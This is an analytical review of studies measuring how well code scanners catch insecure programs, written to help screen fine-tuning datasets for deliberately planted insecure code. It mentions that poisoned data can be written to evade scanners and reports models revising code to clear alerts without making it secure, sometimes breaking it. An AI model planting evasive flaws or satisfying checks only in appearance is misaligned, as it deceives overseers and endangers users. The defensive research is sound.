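A screener who computes a flag rate will count every alert, and two studies give an idea of how much difference that makes. Marquer and colleagues scored Bandit and Semgrep on their 108 package flaws in two ways. Strict scoring requires an alert on the exact line where they located the flaw. Relaxed scoring accepts alerts anywhere in the vulnerable code, up to the number of flawed locations in that code.

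Bandit's recall was 11.8% by the strict count and 59.7% by the relaxed one. Semgrep's was 3.4% and 28.6%. Part of the gap between the two counts arises because a tool can reasonably report a different line from the one the researchers marked. For example, a taint analyser might report the line where untrusted data enters, while the researchers marked the line where the data does harm. But Bandit also raised many alerts, about six in seven of them wrong even by the relaxed count, so some will fall in vulnerable code by chance.

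Bandit is ahead of Semgrep by both counts, whereas Semgrep was well ahead on the CVEs that Gu and colleagues used. The two studies differ in the flaws they tested, their scoring, their tool versions and perhaps their rule sets, so it is hard to say which difference changed the order. A comparison of scanners' recall means little without those details.

Marquer and colleagues also report false alarms, but they count them by alert, so ten alerts on one repaired program count as ten false positives. Bandit's specificity is very poor at 10.4%, where 100% would mean no false alarms, but we can't tell from that figure what share of the repaired programs Bandit flagged.

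Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, do count by case, and on a much larger scale. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. They treated a case as flagged if a tool raised at least one qualifying alert in the files that the fix changed, even if the alert did not concern the flaw.

Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. CodeQL's 2026 release flagged 20.7% and 21.3%. Both tools flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code, so on this measure their alerts did not help distinguish the two.

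Tang and colleagues show how this happened with HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. One version mishandled an empty Content-Length header, and CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a possible overflow in a nearby line. The repair rejected empty headers but left that line alone, so the same warning counted as a true positive before the fix and a false positive after it. Tang and colleagues inspected 39 CodeQL findings behind the largest swings in its scores, and only six involved a line that the repair had changed.

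The 2026 release of CodeQL was no better than the 2021 release at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Recall nearly tripled, from 7.1% to 20.7% of vulnerable cases, but the share of fixed cases flagged rose about as much, from 7.5% to 21.3%. The rules and the method of extracting the code also changed between the two releases.

Some causes of Semgrep's result are particular to this study. A single generic rule produced 63% of its qualifying findings, the same problem as the irrelevant timeout rule but on a much larger scale. In 79% of cases, Semgrep had trouble parsing the code or ran out of time on part of it, although every run reported success.

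These rates are not a reliable guide to Python training data. Files in large C projects are long, and a security fix often changes only a few lines, so most of what a scanner flags in the file remains after the fix. A training example is short enough that the flaw may be the main thing to flag. A dataset alarm's task is also easier than distinguishing a program from its repaired version, because the alarm compares one body of code with another, and ordinary sound code may never call the dangerous functions that an insecure example relies on. But the alarm counts every alert, as Tang and colleagues do, while the gaps in the Python benchmark come from stricter scoring. Those gaps could shrink considerably if every alert counted.

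### Rules written for a known flaw

Custom rules can extend what the scanners do by default, and Marquer and colleagues wanted to know by how much. They chose 38 of their 108 flaws, covering all 37 types, and had a developer with a background in static analysis write rules for Bandit, Semgrep and two other tools. The developer took three months to learn the tools and write the rules, which included 38 for Semgrep, one for each flaw, and four new plugins for Bandit.

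With the custom rules, Semgrep's recall by the relaxed count was 72.1%, compared with 28.6% with its default rules on the full collection. Its precision rose from 21% to 57%. Bandit's recall rose from 59.7% to 76.7%, but its precision fell from 14% to 11%. The before and after figures come from different sets of flaws, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

Semgrep missed more than a quarter of the flawed locations even though the developer knew exactly what each rule had to find. SAGA, which Marquer and colleagues built, found every flaw with one false alarm, but one of its creators had written its definitions of the flaws and annotated the code for this collection. This result shows that SAGA can describe a wide range of flaws, but it doesn't predict how many SAGA would find in unfamiliar code.

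Language models can now do much of the rule writing. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent the public description of a flaw in a Java project, together with the vulnerable and patched code, and had it write a CodeQL query. The agent tested each query on both versions and revised it, up to ten times. Of 130 CVEs, CodeQL's standard queries found 20.0% and the tailored queries found 80.0%. The 20.0% is poor even for large Java projects, because the researchers chose CVEs of types that the standard queries support.

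A tailored query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average, much cheaper than three months of a specialist's time. Some queries found the flaw but also raised false alarms. Across the study's 176 CVEs, 53.4% of the queries flagged the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

Even when rules are easy to write, somebody has to know the flaw first, and this is the main obstacle for a screener. A developer checking an unfamiliar dataset has no description of its flaws and no patched copy. Published inducing examples could supply some rules, such as one for unescaped dots in a list of permitted hosts. Those rules would help if a new dataset contained the same mistakes, but they would be unnecessary for an exact copy of the old dataset, which a text comparison would identify.

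### The rates side by side

The table gives the results for the three scanners. "About" marks a false-positive rate calculated from a study's published figures. The last column matters as much as the rates because the studies differ so much in what they count as a hit.

| Study and code | Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | What the scoring covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, synthetic Python | Bandit | 40.0% | about 17% | Right type of flaw, right method |
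| | CodeQL | 40.8% | about 7.5% | |
| | Semgrep | 65.8% | about 13% | |
| Gu and colleagues, Python CVEs | Bandit | 27.8% | about 20% | Right type of flaw, right method |
| | CodeQL | 31.8% | about 13% | |
| | Semgrep | 40.7% | about 23% | |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o's Python | CodeQL | 34% | about 11% | Reviewers' labels for one type of flaw per sample |
| | Semgrep | 54% | about 31% | |
| | Both agree | 30% | about 6% | |
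| Marquer and colleagues, Python packages, default rules | Bandit | 59.7% | Not comparable | Any alert in the vulnerable code |
| | Semgrep | 28.6% | Not comparable | |
| Marquer and colleagues, Python packages, custom rules | Bandit | 76.7% | Not comparable | Any alert in the vulnerable code |
| | Semgrep | 72.1% | Not comparable | |
| Wang and colleagues, Java CVEs | CodeQL | 20.0% | Not reported | A reported path through code that the patch changed |
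| Tang and colleagues, C and C++ | CodeQL (2026) | 20.7% | 21.3% | Any qualifying alert in the changed files |
| | Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | |

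## Why do scanners miss plausible flaws and flag sound code?

A scanner's recall depends heavily on which programs it scans. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi and colleagues had three language models write programs for three Python benchmarks, then ran Semgrep and Bandit on the programs that worked. Recall ranged from about 4% to 94%.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with its own security tests. Depending on the model, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one of these tests, and the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that failed. BaxBench tests complete web back ends by attacking each running server with real exploits. The exploits succeeded against 41.0% of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, and Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable ones. On RiskyPy, the scanners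 flagged 80.0% to 93.8% of the programs that a language model judged insecure.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek's working programs. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Insecure | Flag rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | about 2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | about 36% | 38.6% |
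| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | about 86% | 47.6% |

In every row, recall is close to the flag rate. A tool that flagged 90% of programs at random would also flag about 90% of the insecure ones. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all the working ones, so an alert did not help predict whether an exploit would succeed. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 93.8% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged about 86% of the secure ones.

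The flag rates differ so much because the benchmarks select tasks in different ways. RiskyPy's tasks were all chosen because a scanner had flagged a solution. Many of them require operations that scanners have rules about, such as parsing XML or running a shell command, so scanners tend to flag a solution whether or not it is safe. SecEvalPlus starts from the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous types of weakness, and many of the flaws it tests for have no code pattern that a rule could match. On BaxBench, the most common alert is about a network setting that every task requires.

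The RiskyPy figures are the least reliable of the three. Two software engineers independently labelled 50 of its programs and agreed on only 33. The judge model agreed with each engineer slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Random errors by the judge would move the measured precision towards the overall share of insecure programs, so the alerts may be somewhat more informative than they appear.

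*SPLASH* found a similarly small difference on a much larger collection of 899 tasks, nearly all in Python, each with security tests. Scanners flagged 15% of the working programs that failed a security test and 12% of those that passed, counting only alerts for the type of flaw the task was about. Some of the tests enforce requirements that aren't in the prompt, and no scanner could be expected to detect violations of those requirements.

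These gaps between recall and the false-positive rate are far smaller than the 23 percentage points in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, where people judged the code by reading it. Scanners may flag the same suspicious lines that reviewers do, while the result of a test or an exploit depends only on what the program does. If so, comparing scanners with reviewers somewhat overstates how well they detect code that an attacker could break.

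Lunghi and colleagues did not test CodeQL, because their method needed a scanner fast enough to run after every line of code. They note that more precise data-flow analysis could change the results.

### Why flaws go unnoticed

Scanners do best when the code contains something visibly dangerous. *SPLASH* includes a program that checks a user's mathematical expression against a blocklist and then runs it with Python's `eval`. The blocklist doesn't make the program safe, but a scanner rule can match the call to `eval`.

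Often the flaw is instead something the programmer left out. One of the paper's examples is a password stored like this:

```python
def store_password(users, name, password):
    users[name] = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The program stores a hash of the password, a scrambled version that nobody can directly reverse. But two users with the same password get the same hash, and SHA-256 is fast, so someone who steals the table can test huge numbers of guesses. A secure version would add a random value, called a salt, to each password and use a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt. The code lacks both, and the function it does contain has many legitimate uses. A rule against SHA-256 would also flag programs that use it to check whether a download is intact.

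Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) report in *Beyond Static Guarantees* that Bandit and Semgrep both failed to flag password hashes that take too little computation to crack (CWE-916) among 1,355 Python samples. Both tools also missed random number generators that are too predictable for security use (CWE-338).

Taint analysis can detect some omissions, such as a missing sanitizer before a database call, because the call marks where the sanitizer is needed. The password program has no path from a visitor's input to a forbidden operation, because it is supposed to pass the password to a hash function.

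Other flaws are mistakes in the program's logic. This function moves money between accounts:

```python
def transfer(accounts, sender, recipient, amount):
    if accounts[sender] < amount:
        raise ValueError("Insufficient funds")
    accounts[sender] -= amount
    accounts[recipient] += amount
```

Suppose a Python function for transferring money checks that the sender has enough. A sender who transfers −100 passes the check, gains 100 and takes it from the recipient. To detect this, a scanner would need a rule that transfers should be positive, and that requirement comes from banking, not from Python. Missing authorization is hard to detect for a similar reason, because nothing in the earlier program that deletes a user's account specifies who should be allowed to delete it.

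Some programs are safe on one server and dangerous on another:

```python
@app.route("/admin")
def admin():
    address = request.headers.get("X-Forwarded-For", request.remote_addr)
    if address != "10.0.0.5":
        abort(403)
    return render_template("admin.html")
```

The program opens the admin page only to one address on the company's network. It reads the visitor's address from a header normally filled in by a proxy, a server between visitors and the program. The check works if the proxy always overwrites that header with the true address, but visitors who can reach the program directly can put any address in it. A scanner could warn about every program that trusts this header, but the file alone doesn't show which situation applies.

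Scanners also have trouble with some language features because the program's behaviour is determined only when it runs. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found 99 papers that discuss their tools' limitations. Of these, 21 mention dynamic features, such as code that a program generates as it runs, and 29 mention language features that the tool doesn't handle.

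A scanner can also follow the data correctly and still miss the flaw because it doesn't recognise where the data ends up:

```python
from acme.tools import run_command

@app.route("/ping")
def ping():
    host = request.args["host"]
    return run_command("ping -c 1 " + host)
```

Suppose `run_command` is the company's own function for passing text to the operating system's shell. A visitor could then run a second command by adding it after the host name. All three scanners recognize direct calls to Python's `subprocess`, but no standard list of sinks includes `run_command`.

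In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such lists matter, though in C and C++ and for a different flaw, memory that a program reserves and never releases. CodeQL found 3 of 50 known cases, and 28 when the researchers told it which functions in each project reserve and release memory. This is the easiest of the causes to fix, at least for someone who knows the project. A screener with thousands of unrelated training examples would have to work out what every unfamiliar function does. Even with the lists, CodeQL missed 22 of the 50 cases, partly because its standard queries mainly track memory that belongs to a single function.

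Sometimes the scanner never properly examined the code. Tang and colleagues looked into 14 vulnerable C and C++ cases in which Semgrep had found nothing. In nine of them, Semgrep's log contained at least one diagnostic message, such as a warning that a rule had timed out. In five, the files Tang and colleagues scored did not match those in the record of the fix.

### Why sound code draws alerts

The network setting on BaxBench is a clear case of an alert that contradicts the task. A Flask program might start its server with this line:

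```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

The address `0.0.0.0` makes a server accept connections from any network. Semgrep's rule warns against it, which makes sense for a developer testing an unfinished program on a laptop, since others on the same network could reach it. But BaxBench runs each application in an isolated container and requires this address because the tests couldn't otherwise reach the server, so the alert isn't evidence of a flaw in the application, even though it describes the line accurately.

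Language models often follow such alerts anyway. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to models as they wrote code, the models removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable, so the exploits failed too. The share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

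Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program works out as it runs. Many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. A filter that used these rules to screen training examples would delete programs for doing what the user asked, and would thin out categories of ordinary software, such as web servers and download tools.

Other false alarms occur because the scanner doesn't recognise a safeguard:

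```python
from acme.files import safe_name

@app.route("/reports")
def report():
    name = safe_name(request.args["name"])
    return send_file("reports/" + name + ".pdf")
```

If `safe_name` removes everything except letters and digits, a visitor can't use the file name to escape from the reports folder. A taint rule that doesn't list the function as a sanitizer may still treat the name as dangerous and report path traversal. The missing entry for `run_command` caused the opposite error, in which the scanner missed a flaw.

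Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, reviewed 500 CodeQL false alarms in Java projects by hand. In the largest group, 36.6%, CodeQL missed a safeguard or some other constraint that made the code safe. In Apache Jena, a database project, CodeQL flagged code that passes a name from a web request to a function that deletes a folder and its contents. But the program first checks the name against its register of datasets, then looks for the folder only under its own database directory, and does not follow links to other places.

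Another 29.4% of the false alarms were in code that attackers could not reach, such as tests and set-up scripts. In 27.6%, CodeQL misidentified who controlled the data or who could see the output. For instance, CodeQL correctly reported that text from a web request affects a file path in Apache Kylin, but only administrators can make that request.

These percentages show the range of causes better than how often each occurs, because Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 50 results from each of the ten queries with the most false alarms. One query, which looks for user input in log files, produced about 61% of the results they sampled from but only a tenth of those they reviewed.

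They rewrote the queries to recognise the safe patterns they had found, which removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms. Applied to the full set of results, the same changes removed only 15.8%, and they also removed 7 of 56 correct results. Such fixes depend heavily on the individual project, because a rule that recognises Kylin's administrators is no use for a project that checks permissions differently.

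A scanner may also see too little of the program. Consider this function:

```python
def remove_upload(name):
    os.remove("uploads/" + name)
```

This function is safe if every function that calls it first checks that `name` is on the user's list of uploaded files, but dangerous if one of them passes on whatever the visitor typed. A scanner that looks only at this function can't determine which is the case, and will flag it if it treats every parameter as untrusted.

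Li, Jiang and colleagues attributed 35.8% of CodeQL's false alarms and 27.0% of Semgrep's in C, C++ and Java projects to truncated context, meaning that the tool failed to follow data across functions or files. Semgrep's largest share of false alarms, 49.3%, came from mistaking a harmless operation for a dangerous one. The researchers developed the categories by hand from 355 warnings, then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sort the false alarms. They checked 425 of its labels and found 88% were right, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

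A better tool could have found the missing context in those projects, but the rest of the program may not exist for a training example. If an example contains only `remove_upload`, neither a scanner nor a human reviewer can determine whether its callers check the name.

Many scanners make such guesses by design, because tracking every value exactly would take too long. The survey of 246 analysers describes a tool that marks a whole array as tainted once the program stores one untrusted value in it. The tool then raises an alert even when the program uses a safe value from that array. A tool that assumed the array was clean would instead miss cases where the program used the untrusted value. Of the 99 papers that discuss limitations, 52 mention such approximations, which can cause false alarms or missed flaws. Choosing a more cautious or more permissive scanner therefore mostly trades one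 kind of error for the other.

### What the absence of alerts is worth

Pourleyli and colleagues tested whether programs without alerts are secure. Their 1,355 samples came from three collections of security-related code and included 424 programs that a language model wrote to be vulnerable. Bandit and Semgrep, run without a severity threshold, raised no alerts on 654 samples. A language model searched those 654 and found 394 candidate flaws in 235 files. A second agent, running the same model, tried to exploit each candidate in an isolated container. It succeeded at least partly in 95 files, or 14.5% of the samples that both scanners passed.

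The 14.5% share is hard to interpret as a rate of insecure code. It leaves out any flaw that GPT-5.4 nano failed to suspect or couldn't exploit, so it could be much too low for collections chosen because they contain risky code. It could also be too high, because the same small model both proposed the flaws and devised the tests for them, and the count includes partial successes. The result does show that a program can pass two scanners at their default thresholds and still be exploited by an automated attack. These collections don't represent ordinary code, so the share should not be applied to it.

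Programs revised in response to a scanner are a special case, because the revision is why they have no alerts. Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of using alerts to improve code. Two, called Comment and Steering, interrupt the model when Semgrep raises an alert, discard the flagged code and have the model continue with the alert in its context. The other two are versions of FDSP, the method mentioned earlier that chooses among several proposed fixes. One version is guided by Bandit and the other by Semgrep.

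On RiskyPy, they tried each of the four methods with each of the three models, which makes 12 comparisons with unrevised code. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

Most of this result can't be explained by a small study failing to confirm real improvements, because the share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the other ten comparisons. With Qwen2.5-72B, for example, Steering raised the share of working programs without alerts from 19.2% to 44.3%, but the share of working, secure programs fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

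When a model removes the cause of an alert, it may fix a real flaw, or it may change code that was already secure, which improves only the scanner's report. It may also break the program, as the Qwen models often did when a repair meant restructuring the code. Finally, it may clear the alert but leave the program insecure, which happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which Steering responded to an alert on RiskyPy. The remaining weakness in those cases may be a different one that the scanner never reported.

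DeepSeek's gains were real by the judge's standard, but it gained almost as much without a scanner. When it criticised and revised its own work, the share of working, secure programs rose by 11.0 points, compared with 11.9 for Steering and 13.7 for FDSP with Bandit.

Many developers run scanners on their code, and some people who assemble training sets filter them the same way. A low flag rate in such a dataset may show only that someone has already removed whatever the scanner would have flagged. Switching to a different scanner may not help much, because Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks. When FDSP revised the smaller Qwen model's RiskyPy programs to satisfy Bandit, Semgrep's flag rate also fell, from 74.0% to 8.2%.

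Someone who wants to plant insecure code in a dataset can also write it so that scanners don't flag it. Scanning therefore works best on datasets where no one tried to make the code pass a scanner, and someone screening a stranger's dataset may have no way to check that.

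## How often is ordinary AI-generated code flagged?

Using a scanner to flag suspicious datasets requires a baseline from ordinary code, much of which language models now write. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, models write roughly half of the code developers commit, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Many fine-tuning sets also consist of model-written answers. If models routinely produce flawed code, deliberately flawed code will be harder to notice.

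Published flag rates for model-written code range from under 1% to 90%, the rate Lunghi and colleagues found on RiskyPy. Most of this variation comes from the choice of tasks and scanner. A dataset with alerts on 40% of its programs would look alarming compared with the low figures, but not with Veracode's.

### Tasks that invite a flaw

*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that Veracode, which sells code scanning, has run on more than 150 models. Each model completes 80 short functions from comments describing what each function should do. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptographic algorithms, and log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's log. Every task can be solved securely or insecurely, and the prompt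 doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result.

The pass rate was 55% in the spring update and 56% in the annual report, so the scanner flagged about 44% to 45% of completions. For Python alone, the spring figures imply a flag rate of 38%.

The flag rate varies widely by type of flaw. In the annual report, Veracode flagged 17% of completions on the SQL injection tasks and 13% on the cryptography tasks, but 85% on cross-site scripting and 88% on log injection. The overall rate therefore depends on how many tasks of each type the test includes. It would be about 15% with only the first two types and about 87% with only the last two.

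The overall pass rate doesn't quite fit these figures either. Each type has the same number of tasks, so the overall rate should be close to the average for the four types, which is 49%. The annual report's average for all models is 56%, yet its averages by model size are all lower, at 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones. The overall rate may leave out some models or tasks. The published figures probably don't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

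In the spring update, Veracode concludes that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities, but its test can't show that. Every task gives the model a chance to introduce one of four flaws, and plenty of ordinary code involves none of them. Veracode also sells the kind of checking it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the result. That doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but they depend entirely on Veracode's scanner and include any errors it makes.

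### One task, most of the flags

*SecDrift* also used tasks that invite flaws, but its flag rate was much lower. Six models wrote 4,152 Python programs for nine tasks, each built around one type of flaw. Bandit or Semgrep raised at least one alert on 515 of the programs (12.4%).

Of those 515 flags, 410 came from one task, which was to write a function that loads a saved configuration. Models usually used `pickle.load`, the standard Python example of unsafe deserialization. Another 65 came from the command injection task, 40 from the path traversal task, and none from the other six tasks.

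The tools flagged 33 of the 235 programs (14.0%) generated from the plainest version of the prompts. These included all 25 programs for the configuration task. Without that task, the rate would be 8 of 210, or 3.8%.

Even the 40 path traversal flags are doubtful evidence of path traversal, because they all came from Bandit's rule B108, which looks for hard-coded temporary directories such as `/tmp`.

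Two reviewers examined 15 programs from each of the six tasks without flags and judged 24 of the 90 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 for the cross-site scripting task. They initially disagreed about 15 of the 90, mostly on cross-site scripting and weak cryptography, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Bandit and Semgrep flagged none of the completions for *SecDrift*'s cross-site scripting task, whereas Veracode's scanner flagged 85% of completions on Veracode's own cross-site scripting tasks.

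The cross-site scripting task asked for code to display a user's profile, much like the profile form in the inducing dataset. An ordinary model apparently makes the same mistake most of the time, even without encouragement to write insecure code. Examples like this wouldn't distinguish the inducing dataset from ordinary code even if the scanner caught them all.

### Where the rates are low

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) notes that models score nearly 100% for security on general coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP, because the tasks are too simple to raise security issues. A baseline flag rate drawn from programming exercises would therefore be close to zero, and a screen using that baseline could wrongly flag a dataset of ordinary web applications.

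Low rates also occur on a benchmark designed to test security. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on four models' answers to coding requests from a benchmark called CyberSecEval. They give percentages without the number of programs:

| Model | Flagged by CodeQL | Flagged by CodeGuru |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% |
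| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% |

Some of these alerts do not concern security. CodeQL's most frequent finding was CWE-563 (26 occurrences), a value that the program stores and never uses. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the alert was wrong because the variable was there to hold a lock. The next most frequent was CWE-390 (16 occurrences), where a program detects an error and does nothing about it.

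The rates may be low partly because the system prompt in the main evaluation explicitly banned vulnerable code. Veracode gave its models no such instruction.

But the main evaluation in *PurpCode* has very different numbers for what appear to be the same models, benchmark and scanner. There, CodeGuru classified 64.5% to 72.3% of the four models' answers as secure, which implies a flag rate of 28% to 36%. The two counts may differ because they cover different languages or severity levels. Without knowing the reason, a screener can't rely on either 0.6% or 36% as a baseline.

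In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) scanned 2,315 snippets from DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT. At least one of four scanners, including Semgrep, reported a potential issue in 114 files, about 4.9% if each snippet is one file. After reviewing the reports by hand, Belozerov and colleagues confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, so more than half of the flagged files were false alarms. Users had supplied the code containing 25 of the 56 vulnerabilities.

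This is the most natural of the samples, but its snippets are in C, C++ and C# and came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scanners apply different rules to Python, so the 4.9% can't serve as a baseline for it.

Refusals can also distort a flag rate. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 424 Python tasks involving risky operations, then scanned the answers with Bandit and CodeQL. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o failed to return valid code for 338 tasks, so a flag rate for that prompt would cover only the other 86, about a fifth of the total. With prompts that required only code, it failed on between 37 and 52 tasks.

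Security advice in the prompt mostly changed the severity of the alerts on GPT-4o's code. High-severity alerts fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while low-severity alerts rose from 32% to 43.5%. Bandit's `-ll` option hides low-severity alerts, so a screener who used it might see an improvement that disappears when all alerts are counted.

### Three scanners on the same code

Scanners disagree even when they examine identical programs, so different tasks can't fully explain the disagreement. In one comparison by Dai and colleagues, the same generated code received a security score of 0.99 from CodeQL, 0.75 from Bandit and 0.65 from Bearer, another static analyser. If the score is the share of programs without findings, as it appears to be, the flag rates were about 1%, 25% and 35%.

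CodeQL's rate is so low partly because it misses flaws. Dai and colleagues give an example in which the task is to run a backup script that the user provides and log the result:

```python
result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

They classify this as OS command injection, because the program runs the script without checking it for malicious commands. CodeQL reported nothing, even with GitHub's extended rules for that type of flaw.

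CodeQL was not clearly wrong, though. The user asked for a program that runs a script, and this one does. It is dangerous if a stranger can choose the script, but harmless if only the administrator can. Some of the disagreement between scanners comes from different definitions of a flaw, and comparing their flag rates can't show which definition is right.

### Vulnerability rates that are really flag rates

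Despite such disagreements, researchers routinely treat one scanner's output as the truth. *The Language of Security* (2026), for instance, counts a snippet as vulnerable if CodeQL's default queries detect at least one CWE, and calls the share of such snippets the "vulnerability rate". Using that rate to judge how well CodeQL detects insecure code would be circular, because the rate is based on CodeQL's own detections.

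A flag rate can also be a poor measure of how much of the code is insecure. If Semgrep's error rates on Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-labelled programs held elsewhere, it would flag about 31% of a collection with no insecure programs and 54% of one where every program was insecure. A developer who halved the share of insecure programs in a model's output, from 40% to 20%, would see the flag rate fall only from about 40% to 36%.

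Flag rates can also change over time without any change in security. Tang and colleagues tracked Semgrep's results on C and C++ code by year, and the shares of vulnerable and fixed code that it flagged rose and fell together. The alerts did not distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code much better than chance in any year.

Using several scanners doesn't remove the circularity. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) scanned Py150k, a large corpus of Python from public repositories, with Bandit, Semgrep and the commercial tool Snyk. It reports that Bandit found 68% of the vulnerabilities discovered, Semgrep 73% and Snyk 81%. The list of vulnerabilities seems to have come from the three scanners themselves, so a flaw that all three missed would not lower these apparent recall figures. On synthetic programs whose flaws were known in advance, Bandit's recall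 was only 40%.

### Human-written code and open datasets

Bandit flagged 6% of the training corpus from *Taught by the Flawed*, which is the closest thing to a flag rate for a large body of ordinary Python. The researchers had expected 10% to 15%, and they acknowledge that some of the flagged entries are false positives. The alerts also include uses of old cryptographic functions such as MD5, which can be harmless when nothing depends on their security.

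Whether a person or a model wrote the code may matter less than one would expect. *Just another copy and paste?* (2024) compared ChatGPT's Java code with answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The comparison is fair because it used the same version of CodeQL and the same 234 queries for both. According to a summary by Belozerov and colleagues, CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the human answers. These are counts of alerts, so they don't give the share of snippets flagged, and the queries cover general code quality as well as security. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, applying one collection of Semgrep security rules to human-written and AI-generated functions in three languages.

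The most useful baseline for a screener would be the security flag rate of an open instruction-tuning dataset (a public collection of requests and replies for fine-tuning), but nobody appears to have published one. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) scanned a Python training set with nearly every Semgrep rule available for the language in June 2024. Many of those rules concern code quality rather than security, so a screener would have to separate out the security rules before using the results.

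For *PurpCode*, Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru on 64,685 snippets from open datasets of vulnerable code. DeepSeek-R1 had translated most of the snippets into Python from other languages. CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in 2,869 of them, a surprisingly low 4.4%. They also had DeepSeek-R1 write 19,284 snippets meant to break particular security rules, and CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in 2,485, or 12.9%. Some of the snippets may not have contained the intended flaw, and CodeGuru was set to report only issues of medium severity or higher.

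Still, CodeGuru flagged 12.9% of the code written to be insecure, almost the same as the 12.4% that Bandit and Semgrep flagged in *SecDrift*, where nobody asked for flaws. Someone who scanned a suspicious dataset with CodeGuru and used *SecDrift*'s rate as the baseline could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

| Code | Scanner and settings | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, risky tasks in four languages | Veracode's own scanner | Count not given | about 44% |
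| *SecDrift*, nine Python tasks | Bandit (`-ll`) or Semgrep ("auto") | 515 of 4,152 | 12.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, CyberSecEval answers | CodeQL | Count not given | 0.7% to 6.1% |
| Belozerov and colleagues, C-family code from ChatGPT conversations | Any of four scanners | 114 files from 2,315 snippets | about 4.9% |
| *Taught by the Flawed*, Python training corpus | Bandit | 6,965 of 113,811 | about 6% |

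### Choosing a baseline

None of these rates can be applied directly to another dataset. A fair baseline needs the same programming language, kinds of task, scanner version, rule set and thresholds as the suspicious dataset. On the generic prompts in *SecDrift*, the flag rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the task. Among the five models that always returned code, it ranged from 11.6% to 16.1%. Replacing the generic terms in a prompt with industry-specific vocabulary changed the rate from 14.0% to 13.2%, which could easily be chance. Matching the tasks is therefore far more important than matching the prompts' wording.

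The surest way to match them is to have a trusted model answer a few hundred requests from the suspicious dataset, then scan its answers and the original ones in the same way. This would work for the inducing dataset because its users never ask for insecure code. It would also cancel out alerts that the task makes unavoidable, such as the one for the network setting on BaxBench.

The trusted model will also introduce some flaws, so which model is used matters. On Veracode's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the time, while more than half of the models passed 50% to 53% of the time. Comparing answers from two or three models would show how much the baseline depends on the choice of model.

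The secure examples that accompany the inducing dataset would probably give too low a baseline, because they are supposed to be secure and ordinary model-written code often isn't. A screen that used this baseline would flag datasets that are no worse than usual. The secure examples are well suited to testing whether a scanner can detect the flaws at all, because they closely match the insecure ones.

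If the original requests are unavailable or unsuitable, logs of real conversations could supply ordinary requests. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found code written by ChatGPT in 82,843 of the 837,989 conversations it examined from WildChat, a public collection. The screener would have to select the Python examples and match the mix of tasks. Otherwise, the baseline would have the same problem as the published rates.

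The screener also needs to prepare both sets of programs the same way, for example by joining completions to their templates in both sets or in neither. Refusals and empty answers should not count as clean programs. Dai and colleagues show a case in which a method for making code more secure left only an import and a function header, which no scanner would flag.

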